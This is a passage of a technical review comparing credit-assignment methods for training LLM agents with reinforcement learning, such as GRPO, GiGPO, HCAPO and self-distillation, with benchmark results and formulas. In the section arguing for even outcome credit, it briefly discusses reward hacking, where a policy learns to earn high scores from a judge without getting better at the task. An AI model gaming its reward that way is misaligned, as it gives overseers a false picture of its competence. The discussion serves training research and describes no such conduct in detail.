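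Before developing the method, the researchers checked how SDPO's loss is distributed across an answer. They took wrong answers from Qwen3-4B to science questions and had Claude Opus 5 identify the first faulty sentence in each. SDPO's teacher had a correct solution in its input. The table gives the average divergence per token between teacher and student.

| Subject | Before the error | Faulty sentence |
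|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Physics | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Materials science | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The loss was thus stronger on the correct part than on the mistake. This goes against the hope that dense feedback will concentrate on the mistake, at least when the teacher has read a solution. Wording may vary most at the start of an answer, and the comparison does not control for this. Even so, a full-length update would still apply a loss to differences in wording where the reasoning is correct.

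The kind of feedback seems decisive. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compared teachers given a critique of the answer with teachers given only a reference solution. With accurate critiques, the training signal concentrated on the errors and was several times stronger there. Teachers with these critiques also shifted probability towards words that begin a self-correction, such as "wait" and "but", while teachers with only a solution did not.

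ROSD's ablations point the same way. The table gives average accuracy over four science subjects and a tool-use test.

| Model | SDPO | ROSD | ROSD, loss on the whole answer | ROSD, solution instead of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.02% | 72.83% | 69.73% | 67.56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.50% | 73.45% | 72.34% | 70.50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.30% | 53.38% | 52.26% | 51.03% |

With an explanation as the feedback, excluding the correct opening from training added 3.1 points for the first model and 1.1 for each of the others. Using an explanation instead of a full solution added 2.4 to 5.3 points, so excluding the opening helped about half as much as improving the feedback. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain from excluding the opening came from biology, which had only 50 test questions, and training on the whole answer did slightly better in two of the other subjects.

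ROSD and HINT-SD also differ in how they handle what follows the mistake. HINT-SD leaves out later turns unless the model identifies them, while ROSD trains on everything after the error. Earlier measurements of hindsight advice in agents suggested that the advice loses its value after the first error, which would favour stopping there. ROSD's results don't contradict this, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version that trained on the faulty sentence alone. The text after an error in a single answer is also shorter and simpler than six more turns with a customer.

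If training on correct steps damages them, narrower training should also preserve other skills better. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model on competition mathematics and on the subjects it hadn't trained on. ROSD did much better than SDPO. After training on tool use, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.31% on the other tests with ROSD and 2.88% with SDPO. But GRPO, which assigns credit uniformly, had the best average in all ten combinations of model and training subject. For skills outside the training data, the type of training signal seems to have mattered more than how narrowly each method applied it.

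*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) applies the loss to every token but narrows the signal by giving the teacher a successful attempt from the same group as well as the correct answer. As long as the failed attempt matches the successful one word for word, teacher and student largely agree. At the first difference, the teacher strongly favours the successful continuation, and this preference fades after another 15 to 20 tokens. About 55% of the total signal fell within eight tokens of the first difference, compared with 19% for a teacher given only the answer.

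On a recent mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B reached 28.1% with this method, 25.0% with SDPO and 21.6% with GRPO. A training step took about twice as long as with GRPO. The method also needs a success to compare with. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the fraction of attempts that fail and have a successful counterpart is

$$(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big).$$

For the lamp exchange, with $p = 0.25$ and four attempts, this is 43%. At a success rate of 1%, it is only 7%, even with eight attempts. Tasks that the agent almost never completes would benefit least, and outcome rewards are also weakest on those tasks.

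The first difference between two attempts is also not necessarily a mistake. In these experiments, it typically came 28 tokens into an answer on easy problems and 84 tokens in on hard ones. This is early for an error in a long solution, and some of these differences must be harmless changes of wording. The problem could be worse for agents, because two lamp exchanges might differ in the first sentence of reasoning at turn 1, long before the choice that matters. Li and colleagues did not test multi-turn tasks.

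### Diagnosing every turn

A successful attempt may not make good feedback for an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, gave the teacher another model's complete successful trajectory at every turn. Training with this teacher lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate from 27.2% to 22.5% on retail customer-service tasks and from 21.8% to 17.4% in WebShop. They attribute the decline to the teacher favouring actions that matched the demonstration, even when those actions didn't suit the student's situation.

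Liu and colleagues then kept the dense training and changed the feedback. Their method is called HINT but is unrelated to HINT-SD. The model reads the finished attempt and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. For each turn, the teacher receives the history, the diagnosis, the environment's immediate response and the final outcome, but none of the later actions. The loss covers every turn with a usable diagnosis, whether or not the turn was at fault.

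HINT reached 34.9% on the retail tasks and 68.8% in WebShop, compared with 33.2% and 65.0% for GRPO. It used one attempt per task instead of eight, and about half the computing time on the retail tasks. Its margin over GRPO on those tasks is small, but it did clearly better than the demonstration teacher, which also trained the agent densely but made it worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm came from the teacher's input, not from dense self-distillation itself.

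They also measured how the loss was distributed within turns where the agent called the wrong tool. In one case, the agent invented a customer's name and searched for it instead of asking who the customer was. The loss was concentrated on the invented name when the teacher had read only the error message, and on the choice of tool when it had the diagnosis. Across all such turns, the tool's name received 2.2% of the loss with the error message and 37.6% with the diagnosis.

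One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses by hand and found 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, and the rest wrong or useless. In HINT, a bad diagnosis distorts the target for one turn among many. In HINT-SD, choosing the wrong turn can leave the real mistake uncorrected. Dense training is therefore less sensitive to errors in locating the fault. But the study's ablations vary what the teacher reads, not which turns receive the loss, so they don't show whether training only on the faulty turns would have worked even better.

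## The case for spreading outcome credit evenly

A method that corrects only the faulty turns must first find them. GRPO needs only the final scores, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

Doing without a judge also removes something the agent could learn to exploit. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, it scored answers by fixed rules instead of using neural reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reason, which was that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy learns to earn high scores without getting better at the task. A judge that scores every turn presumably gives the policy more to exploit than a single check at the end.

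The errors from even credit are also fairly harmless. Pernot and Retault prove that its errors on routine turns average out over many attempts, though they add noise, whereas a biased judge makes the same error every time.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes an apparent exception. In a group with both successes and failures, tool calls get negative total credit if the failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones, as would happen if an agent kept searching before it failed. But negative total credit doesn't necessarily push the agent away from tools, because the updates on routine turns cancel out even when the average advantage on those turns is negative. The imbalance becomes a problem when something else, such as taking several training steps on the same batch, stops the updates from cancelling.

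The remaining argument is about coverage, the share of necessary turns that receive any training signal. A successful lamp exchange requires the account lookup, the order, the list of versions, the right product record and the submission. If training rewarded only the submission, coverage would be one fifth, and an agent that often skipped the list of versions would get no direct reward for fetching it. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reason for assigning the final reward to every intermediate response. Coverage matters less for steps that the agent already takes reliably. If every attempt opens with the account lookup, the agent doesn't need to learn that step.

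### What outcome scores can teach in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome scores takes more data than learning from step scores by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This limit holds even though one score per attempt seems to provide much less information than one score per step.

Their method splits a set of scored attempts in half. On the first half, it looks for a function $\hat r$ that gives every step a reward, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to that attempt's total. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in step rewards for the second half, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs them. The error in judging a policy $\pi$ this way is, up to constants, at most

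$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. To keep the bound constant, $N$ has to grow with $H^3$, so doubling the length of a task could require eight times as many attempts.

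The proof needs four conditions:

- One policy has collected all the data in advance.
- The total score is a sum of step rewards.
- The candidate reward functions include the true one.
- $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is small, so the data include enough examples of whatever the new policy would do.

The last condition is hard to meet with language models. Jia and colleagues point out that when each state contains the whole text so far, covering states and actions is essentially the same as covering whole trajectories. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of ten turns, the ratio of their probabilities for the complete correct attempt is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

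The theorem also gives no support for crediting each turn equally, because the method works out a separate reward for each step from outcomes alone. The result supports the claim that outcome scores can contain the information needed to assign credit. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome training does worse in practice, the algorithms are probably the cause.

A common way to assign credit to individual steps is to score each step by how often the model succeeds after taking it. Some process reward models do this, including the automated one for mathematics described earlier. Jia and colleagues also constructed a task in which the policy that maximises these scores falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. Scoring steps by their advantage avoids this problem because it subtracts the agent's success rate before the step.

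*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to agents that collect their own data. Outcome scores are again enough to learn efficiently under a similar coverage condition. But the paper also gives a two-step task in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, the number of parameters in the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes roughly $d^2$. Outcome feedback can therefore be almost as good as step feedback or exponentially worse, depending on the task.

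Training on outcomes can produce step-level knowledge as a by-product. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and predicts whether the solution is right. For the predictions to be accurate, the thoughts must contain information about which steps were correct, provided that the outcome depends closely on those steps and the model can't guess it from a superficial cue. The first condition is doubtful for agents, because they can make a wrong move and recover.

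### What developers report

DeepSeek has used even credit for agents at a large scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes GRPO training with a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agent tasks, plus a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. The agent tasks included 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks. The developers exclude some failed outputs from the update when the current model has moved too far from the one that produced them, but they exclude whole outputs rather than individual turns.

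For the successor model, DeepSeek again trained specialist models with GRPO, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On tasks that a program can't easily check, a generative reward model graded trajectories using a rubric. DeepSeek then distilled the specialists into one model, using that model's own trajectories. This stage provided token-level feedback from the specialists, but it involved no search for the action that caused a failure.

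Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among as many as 100 subagents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator's reward combines performance with two auxiliary terms whose weights change over training, but the full algorithm isn't public. This makes it hard to tell how finely Moonshot assigns credit.

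Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has added localised feedback that it calls "targeted RL with textual feedback". *Composer 2.5*, the company's announcement of its then-latest coding model, explains that it did so because credit assignment gets harder as attempts grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The news article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the text supplements ordinary rewards, for instance after an incorrect tool call.

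These choices are weak evidence about which placement is best. DeepSeek's models show that even credit is good enough to train capable agents, but a developer may also prefer it because it is simple and takes little compute.

### How much of a task the final check exposes

In September 2026, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, made the most direct experimental case for even credit. They start from a measure they call verifier information density,

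$$V_d = \frac{k}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of turns in the chain that success depends on, and $k$ is the number of those turns whose correctness the automatic check exposes separately. In the lamp exchange, $C$ is 5 if we count the three lookups, the right product record and the submission. A check of the database can register only the submission, so $k$ is 1 and $V_d$ is 0.2.

The check can't detect mistakes in the other four turns because those turns only read information. Reading a product record doesn't change the database, even if it is the wrong record. Detecting that mistake would require a reference solution or a judge to specify the goal at that point. Without one of these, $V_d$ can't exceed the fraction of the chain that changes the environment's state.

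Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in retail tasks from τ²-bench. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came on a single turn, the final change to the database. Success took a chain of five to eight tool calls, which puts $V_d$ between about 0.12 and 0.20. The early calls were necessary because, in every successful attempt they examined, the final change used product or order numbers that earlier calls had returned. Of the 76 distinct identifiers, 72 did not appear in the user's instructions.

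Other benchmarks have the same limitation. SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can repair software, runs its tests once on the finished repair. OSWorld, which tests computer use, inspects the final state. BFCL v3 checks the state after every turn, but this exposes only about two steps in a chain of five or six, which gives a $V_d$ of about 0.4.

### One batch and several ways to divide the credit

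The main experiment used Qwen3-14B on τ²-bench retail tasks. In each repetition, the untrained agent attempted eight tasks six times each. Zhou and colleagues then trained several copies of the agent on those same 48 attempts, with one policy update per copy, and tested them on 19 other tasks. This way, no copy could benefit from luckier training data. The control works only for the first update, since after that each copy would collect different attempts. The experiment therefore can't show what happens over a full training run.

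Most copies used a partial score for each attempt, based on how much of the required database change the agent had made. Comparing these scores within a group gave each attempt an advantage $A_i$. With even credit, every turn received $A_i$. In the progress-based version, turn $t$ received

$$a_t = A_i\,\frac{\Delta S_t}{\sum_u \Delta S_u},$$

where $\Delta S_t$ is the progress made on that turn, with negative values counted as zero. Usually one turn got everything. A third version, the shuffled control, moved the same weights to randomly chosen turns. Gradient clipping kept the updates equally long, although even credit started with a larger total.

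The table gives the average share of required database fields that ended up with the right value on the test tasks.

| Score for each attempt | Turns that got the credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | none | 0.522 |
| Partial | every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial, rounded to three levels | every turn | 0.560 |
| Partial | turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial | random turns | 0.513 |
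| Success or failure | every turn | 0.484 |

Spreading credit evenly beat progress-based credit in all five repetitions, by 0.053 on average. On the benchmark's official measure, the success rate was 36.7% before training, 40.3% after training with even credit, and 34.0% after training with progress-based credit.

Moving the concentrated credit to random turns made no clear difference. Zhou and colleagues infer that concentrating credit hurts performance and that the choice of turns matters less. But the random version had only four repetitions, and it scored 0.014 higher than the progress-based version, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.10. Choosing the progress turns could therefore have raised the score by more than 0.053, the entire gap between the progress-based version and even credit. The control is still useful, because a method that credits a few chosen turns should beat the same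 amount of credit on random turns before anyone attributes its success to the choice.

Coverage explains the result for progress turns better than the result for random ones. Credit on progress turns nearly always misses the lookups, whereas credit on a random turn misses most of the chain in any one attempt but reaches every turn about equally often over many attempts. Its average update should point in roughly the same direction as the update from even credit, but with more noise. With 48 attempts and one update, that noise could account for much of the loss. Clipping makes the problem worse because it fixes the length of the update regardless of how much of the update is noise.

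The lowest score in the table also came from even credit, but with a simple success-or-failure reward. That reward gave a usable signal in 65% of groups on average, compared with 90% for partial scores, because it left more groups with identical outcomes. Just three score levels restored nearly all the benefit of partial scores. The experiment therefore supports partial scores as much as even credit.

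Training on outcome rewards can improve agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with outcome-only GRPO outperformed their base models even when both could make many attempts at each task. One update on 48 attempts is too little evidence to conclude that outcome rewards generally harm agents.

The effects are also small compared with the variation between test sessions. When Zhou and colleagues retested four trained copies in a new session, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. For the main comparisons, they tested all versions in the same session, which removes shifts that affect every version equally but not random variation between individual attempts.

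Weaker agents showed no difference between the placements. Qwen3-4B completed the necessary chain in 24% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14B model, and Llama-3.1-8B passed 2% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues had expected no difference for such agents, since an agent that rarely completes the chain gives training little to reinforce. But almost any theory of credit would predict the same, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attempts in a group score alike.

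### Replications, and the difference between breadth and size

On BFCL v3, with Qwen3-8B and eight repetitions, crediting only the steps visible to the checker lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with even credit, and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4 points. The two differed by only 0.2 points, with an interval within ±3.1, so BFCL v3 gives stronger evidence than τ²-bench that choosing the visible steps brought little benefit.

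Zhou and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model specialised in tool use. In the first eight repetitions, concentrated credit did 3.4 points worse, with an interval that just included zero. In a further 20, planned in advance, it did 5.4 points worse, with an interval from 3.4 to 7.3. Across all 32 repetitions, including four from an intermediate replication, concentrated credit did worse in 29, and the average deficit was 4.8 points.

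Standard even credit gives each turn the full advantage, so a ten-turn attempt receives ten times as much total credit as an attempt in which only one turn is credited. To separate the effect of spreading credit from the effect of increasing it, Zhou and colleagues ran another 20 repetitions with ToolACE, holding the total fixed and changing only the number of turns that shared it. The table gives differences in success rate, in percentage points.

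| Turns that shared the fixed total | Compared with all turns, same total | Compared with standard even credit |
|---|---|---|
| One | −4.8 | −8.1 |
| Visible to the checker, about three | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| Random, about three | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| All turns | 0 | −3.3 |

Widening the credit from one turn to the visible steps, and then to all tool calls, improved the result each time. This is the study's best evidence that coverage matters. But the right-hand column shows that the total amount of credit matters too. Concentrating credit on the visible steps scored 5.0 points below standard even credit. With equal totals, the gap was 1.7 points, which could be chance. About two thirds of the original gap therefore seems to come from giving less credit overall.

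Doubling the learning rate for the visible steps reduced their deficit from 5.0 to 2.4 points, which also suggests that size matters. The comparison isn't clean, because that version moved about a hundred times further from the original model in KL divergence than the version with standard even credit. Three random turns did almost as well as all turns. This also fits the coverage account poorly, but it is what one would expect if random placement averages out to even credit.

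A smaller test on BFCL v3 with Qwen3-8B used reward-to-go, a classical method that credits each turn according to the progress still to come. A lookup before the final change gets as much credit as the change, while turns after the change get none. Over five repetitions, reward-to-go scored 2.5 points higher than spreading the same total over all turns, with an interval from −1.9 to +6.9. It scored 4.5 points higher than crediting the visible steps. Crediting the earlier turns seems to have helped, and there was no sign that the agent needed credit on turns after the last progress.

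### When targeted credit wins

Zhou and colleagues built a 12-turn simulation to see what would happen with a more informative check. Only some turns matter. Each of these has one correct action, which counts only if the agent has also got every earlier turn in the chain right. The targeted version receives separate feedback on the turns that the check exposes, and both versions receive the same total credit.

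| Share of the chain exposed | Targeted score minus even-credit score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 1 | +0.36 |

Targeted and even credit perform equally well when the check exposes about 81% of the chain. For chains of 4 to 10 turns, this point ranged from 75% to 91%. Real benchmarks expose far less, between 15% and 40%. With full exposure, however, targeted credit scored 0.89 and even credit 0.53. Accurate information about every step made a much larger difference than any change in credit placement did in Zhou and colleagues' results with real agents.

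The crossover did not appear in tests with a real model, Qwen3-8B. Reference solutions were used to identify correct lookups so that training could credit those as well, but concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. This is some evidence that extra information isn't always enough to give concentrated credit an advantage, though a related set of tests had only four repetitions and compared versions from separate test sessions.

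Evidence from search agents is more favourable to step-level information. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives extra credit to steps that find evidence relevant to the question. It beat GRPO by an average of 4.96 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.64 with a 30-billion-parameter one. GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, compares actions taken in the same situation and derives step credit from their outcomes. It did worse than GRPO on two of the five benchmarks. Dividing credit more finely helped more reliably when it added new information about the task.

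The main experiments in *Coverage, Not Targeting* add no such information. They divide one score differently among the turns, and they target the turn where the database changed, which may be far from the mistake. In the failed lamp exchange, they target turn 8, where the agent submits the wrong lamp. The agent chose that lamp at turn 4, but that turn gets no credit or blame because it only reads a product record. The poor results for progress-based credit are therefore evidence against using database changes to locate mistakes, but the experiments don't test a method that identifies turn 4 and tells the agent which lamp to choose.

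## Keeping every action in training but weighting each one

Several methods fall between crediting all turns equally and correcting only the faulty ones. They keep every turn in the update but weight it by an estimate of how much it mattered, so a poor estimate gives a turn too much or too little weight without dropping it from training. The estimate has to use far fewer resources than the critic in Diluted Doors. It also has to be fairly accurate, because critic errors harm turn-level credit the most when critical decisions are rare.

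### Attempts that meet in the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues published in May 2025, takes its estimates from the attempts that GRPO has already collected. When an agent shops for the same product eight times, several attempts will reach the same page of search results, and some will return to it after a wrong click. The training program finds such repeated states by looking for identical observations, then compares what followed each visit. It scores a visit at turn $t$ by the discounted return

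$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so a reward that arrives later counts for less. Standardising these returns over all visits to the state, as GRPO does with whole attempts, gives a local advantage $A^S_t$. The total is

$$A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t,$$

where $A^E$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the attempt. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it.

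They illustrate this with the WebShop attempt described earlier, in which the agent opens a wrong item (the second on the results page) before buying the right one (the first). In another attempt, the agent reaches the same page but moves on to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the purchase comes three turns after the wrong click and one turn after the right one.

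| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Local advantage | GRPO advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.90 | +0.91 | +1 | +1.91 |
| Open the second item | 0.73 | +0.48 | +1 | +1.48 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.39 | −1 | −2.39 |

The ranking is right, but the wrong click still receives positive credit, more than GRPO alone would give it. Its local advantage is positive because the third action did even worse. Both clicks belong to the attempt that succeeded, so only the discount makes their credit differ.

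In the lamp exchange, all four attempts reach the same list of versions. Ignoring the discount, choosing the mains lamp at turn 4 now gets −1.15 instead of −0.58. Turns 5 to 10 stay at −0.58 because every attempt that reaches those states fails, leaving no successful attempt to compare with. The numbers on turns 1 to 3 also double, but they still cancel out because every attempt took the same action there.

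GiGPO had higher success rates than GRPO in tests with two Qwen2.5 models. On ALFWorld, success rose from 72.8% to 86.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 90.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, it rose from 56.8% to 65.0% and from 66.1% to 72.8%, respectively. A variant that skips the division by the standard deviation reached 67.4% and 75.2% on WebShop. GiGPO's extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training step. Removing either the local or the trajectory advantage lowered the results substantially.

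GiGPO needs repeated states, which are common in ALFWorld. Fewer than 35% of the states in a group of attempts occurred only once. Early in training, more than a fifth occurred at least ten times, partly because the agent was stuck in loops. Customer-service conversations probably have far fewer exact matches, since a simulated customer rarely phrases a reply the same way twice. When no states repeat, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones.

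Looser matching would worsen a problem that *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out: identical observations can follow different histories. For example, two household agents may stand at the same sink with the same objects in view, but only one has already cooled the pot it is carrying. Washing the pot is worth more to the agent that has cooled it, and collecting more attempts won't correct the comparison. A later method, HGPO, therefore takes history into account when grouping visits.

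### Telling good actions from lucky ones

Even when states are matched correctly, an action may have been tried only once or twice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, describe a state that an agent reaches in eight attempts. The agent succeeds in six of the seven attempts where it takes action A and in the one attempt where it takes action B. Ignoring the discount, GiGPO gives B a local advantage of +0.38 and the seven visits with A an average of −0.05, even though one success is very little evidence that B is better.

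Li and colleagues call this "divergent anchor bias". The share of repeated states with such lopsided samples rose from 9% to 28% during training, because an agent that has found a good action only occasionally tries the others.

Most of this is noise rather than bias in the sense used earlier. When B fails, it gets a large penalty, and the effects of luck should roughly cancel out over many batches. Increasing the number of attempts per task from eight to ten also helped, raising GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 87.5% to 90.6%. That gain is more than half the size of the one Li and colleagues got from their own method with eight attempts.

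That method, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), first averages the returns of all visits with the same action $u$, then pulls the average towards the mean $\mu$ of the state:

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa \mu}{n_u + \kappa}.$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of visits with that action, $\bar G_u$ is their average return, and $\kappa$ is 2 in the experiments. ECPO standardises the results across actions and multiplies them by a second factor, which measures how far the choice of action explains the returns:

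$$g = \tanh\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)\frac{B}{B+W}.$$

$B$ is the variance between the actions' averages, $W$ is the variance among visits with the same action, and $n$ is the total number of visits.

In the example, the first step moves B's estimate from 1 to 0.92, which looks like the right correction. But standardising then divides by the spread of the corrected estimates, which is tiny, and B's advantage comes out at +1.34, larger than under GiGPO. The second factor is 0.02 and brings this down to 0.03, so it does nearly all the useful work. (The experiments also used thresholds for some states that this calculation leaves out.)

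In training, however, the two parts helped about equally. On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first alone raised the success rate from 87.5% to 89.8%, the second alone to 89.6%, and both together to 92.7%. The first part may help mainly because averaging over visits with the same action removes some of the luck in what followed, and less because it is cautious about rare actions. With 7 billion parameters, the full method gained only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop.

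AdaStep, from October 2026, reaches almost the same ratio from an explicit goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, look for the weight $w$ that brings the local advantage, before standardising, as close as possible to the true advantage $A^\ast$ in a given state. Minimising the expected value of $(wA^S - A^\ast)^2$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^S A^\ast]}{\mathbb{E}[(A^S)^2]} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}.$$

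The second step assumes that the visits are independent. The numerator is the variance that comes from the choice of action, and the last term is the variance that remains once the action is fixed. The weight $w$ is 1 when all the variance comes from the action, and 0 when it all comes from what happens later, in which case only the GRPO advantage remains.

In one WebShop case, the agent correctly clicked the "three meat" flavour on the same product page in two successful attempts, one taking 8 steps and the other 23. GiGPO assigned the click a value of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, while AdaStep assigned +1.07 and +0.35.

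With Qwen2.5-7B, AdaStep raised success from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. It beat every fixed value of $\omega$ that Wang and colleagues tried, so strengthening or weakening local credit uniformly doesn't explain the gain. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, AdaStep gained 9.4 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, GiGPO and GRPO both scored 71.1%, which suggests that adding local credit doesn't always help.

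AdaStep and ECPO handle limited evidence differently. AdaStep computes its ratio only if every action in the state has at least two visits, and otherwise keeps the local advantage at full weight. Action B would therefore keep all the credit it got by luck. Yet full weight worked best in these cases. Setting the weight to zero lowered success from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld, no better than GiGPO, and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop. Uncertain local credit therefore seems worth keeping, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lucky actions are a major source of harm. An intermediate weight scored 77.0% on WebShop, below both extremes, so chance may account for several points in these comparisons.

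### Judging actions once the outcome is known

Another approach is to look back from a success and work out which actions it depended on. Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this idea as hindsight credit assignment in 2019. As Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain it, the central quantity is the ratio between the probability of an action given the eventual outcome and its ordinary probability. For a success, Bayes' rule turns this into

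$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

In the lamp exchange, choosing the battery lamp raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 1, so its ratio is 4. The ratio for the mains lamp is 0. The ratio for the account lookup is 1, because looking up the account in a slightly different way would not change the chance of success.

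Classical versions train a separate model to estimate $h$. Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (HCAPO), which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the agent's own model. The program puts the successful final state into the prompt and computes how probable the model then finds each action it took. Let $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ be the average probability per token (a geometric mean). HCAPO divides it by its mean over the attempt and limits extreme values:

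$$\eta_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}\right).$$

It then multiplies $\eta_t$ by the discounted return, standardises the product and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. This takes 8.3% of training time, since the model only scores existing text.

The change of denominator can change which action gets the most credit. Suppose that in the successful lamp exchange, the model gives the battery lamp a probability of 0.90 in hindsight and each of the six routine actions 0.99. The original ratio is 0.90/0.25, or 3.6, for the lamp and about 1 for the others. HCAPO's ratio is 0.92 for the lamp and 1.01 for the others, so the decisive choice gets slightly less credit than routine actions such as the account lookup. This happens because HCAPO's estimate partly measures how predictable an action is, rather than how much it contributed.

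HCAPO also can't find the fault in a failed attempt, because the return is zero and so the product is zero for every action. In successful attempts, it discards negative hindsight signals to avoid doing harm, so it can favour some actions but never penalise a wrong one.

Despite this, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.8 points above GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO was only 0.6 points, and Tan and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning the baselines. On WebShop, HCAPO scored 73.8%, above one variant of GiGPO (72.8%) but below the other (75.2%). The gain over GRPO may not be due only to successful weighting. For example, HCAPO discounts later rewards, which alone favours shorter attempts. WebShop attempts were shorter, at 5.8 steps compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

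An optional step that smooths the hindsight values over neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld score to 96.9%. This gain is much larger than HCAPO's lead over GiGPO, and it comes from localising credit less sharply.

### Improbable responses as a sign of a critical turn

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (GACA), from September 2026, keeps GiGPO's two advantages and changes how it mixes them. Its premise is that an agent is less certain at turns where the choice matters. If $H_t$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the whole response at turn $t$, and $\bar H$ is the average of $H_t$ over the attempt, then

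$$c_t = \frac{H_t}{\bar H}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S_t.$$

The local comparison provides 75% of the credit for a turn of average improbability and all of the credit for a turn twice as improbable as average.

This score is easy to compute but indirect. Suppose the response at turn 4 has 200 tokens and only one of them names the lamp. Choosing the battery lamp, at a probability of 0.25, adds 0.007 to the average, and choosing the mains lamp adds 0.001. Ordinary variation in wording could easily hide either amount. The score also depends on which response is given in the same situation, so the rare right choice counts as more critical than the common wrong one.

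There is some evidence that the score tracks real uncertainty. The paper took a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring turn from each of 32 ALFWorld attempts and sampled 32 new responses at each turn. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the higher-scoring turn and 10.4% at the lower-scoring one, a difference of 7.5 points (95% interval 2.5 to 13.3). This shows that the agent's actions vary more at higher-scoring turns, but it doesn't show that the variation affects the outcome.

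GACA's ablations are the most useful in this group of papers because they change only how the two advantages are mixed. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Weight on the local advantage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (trajectory advantage only) | 85.94% |
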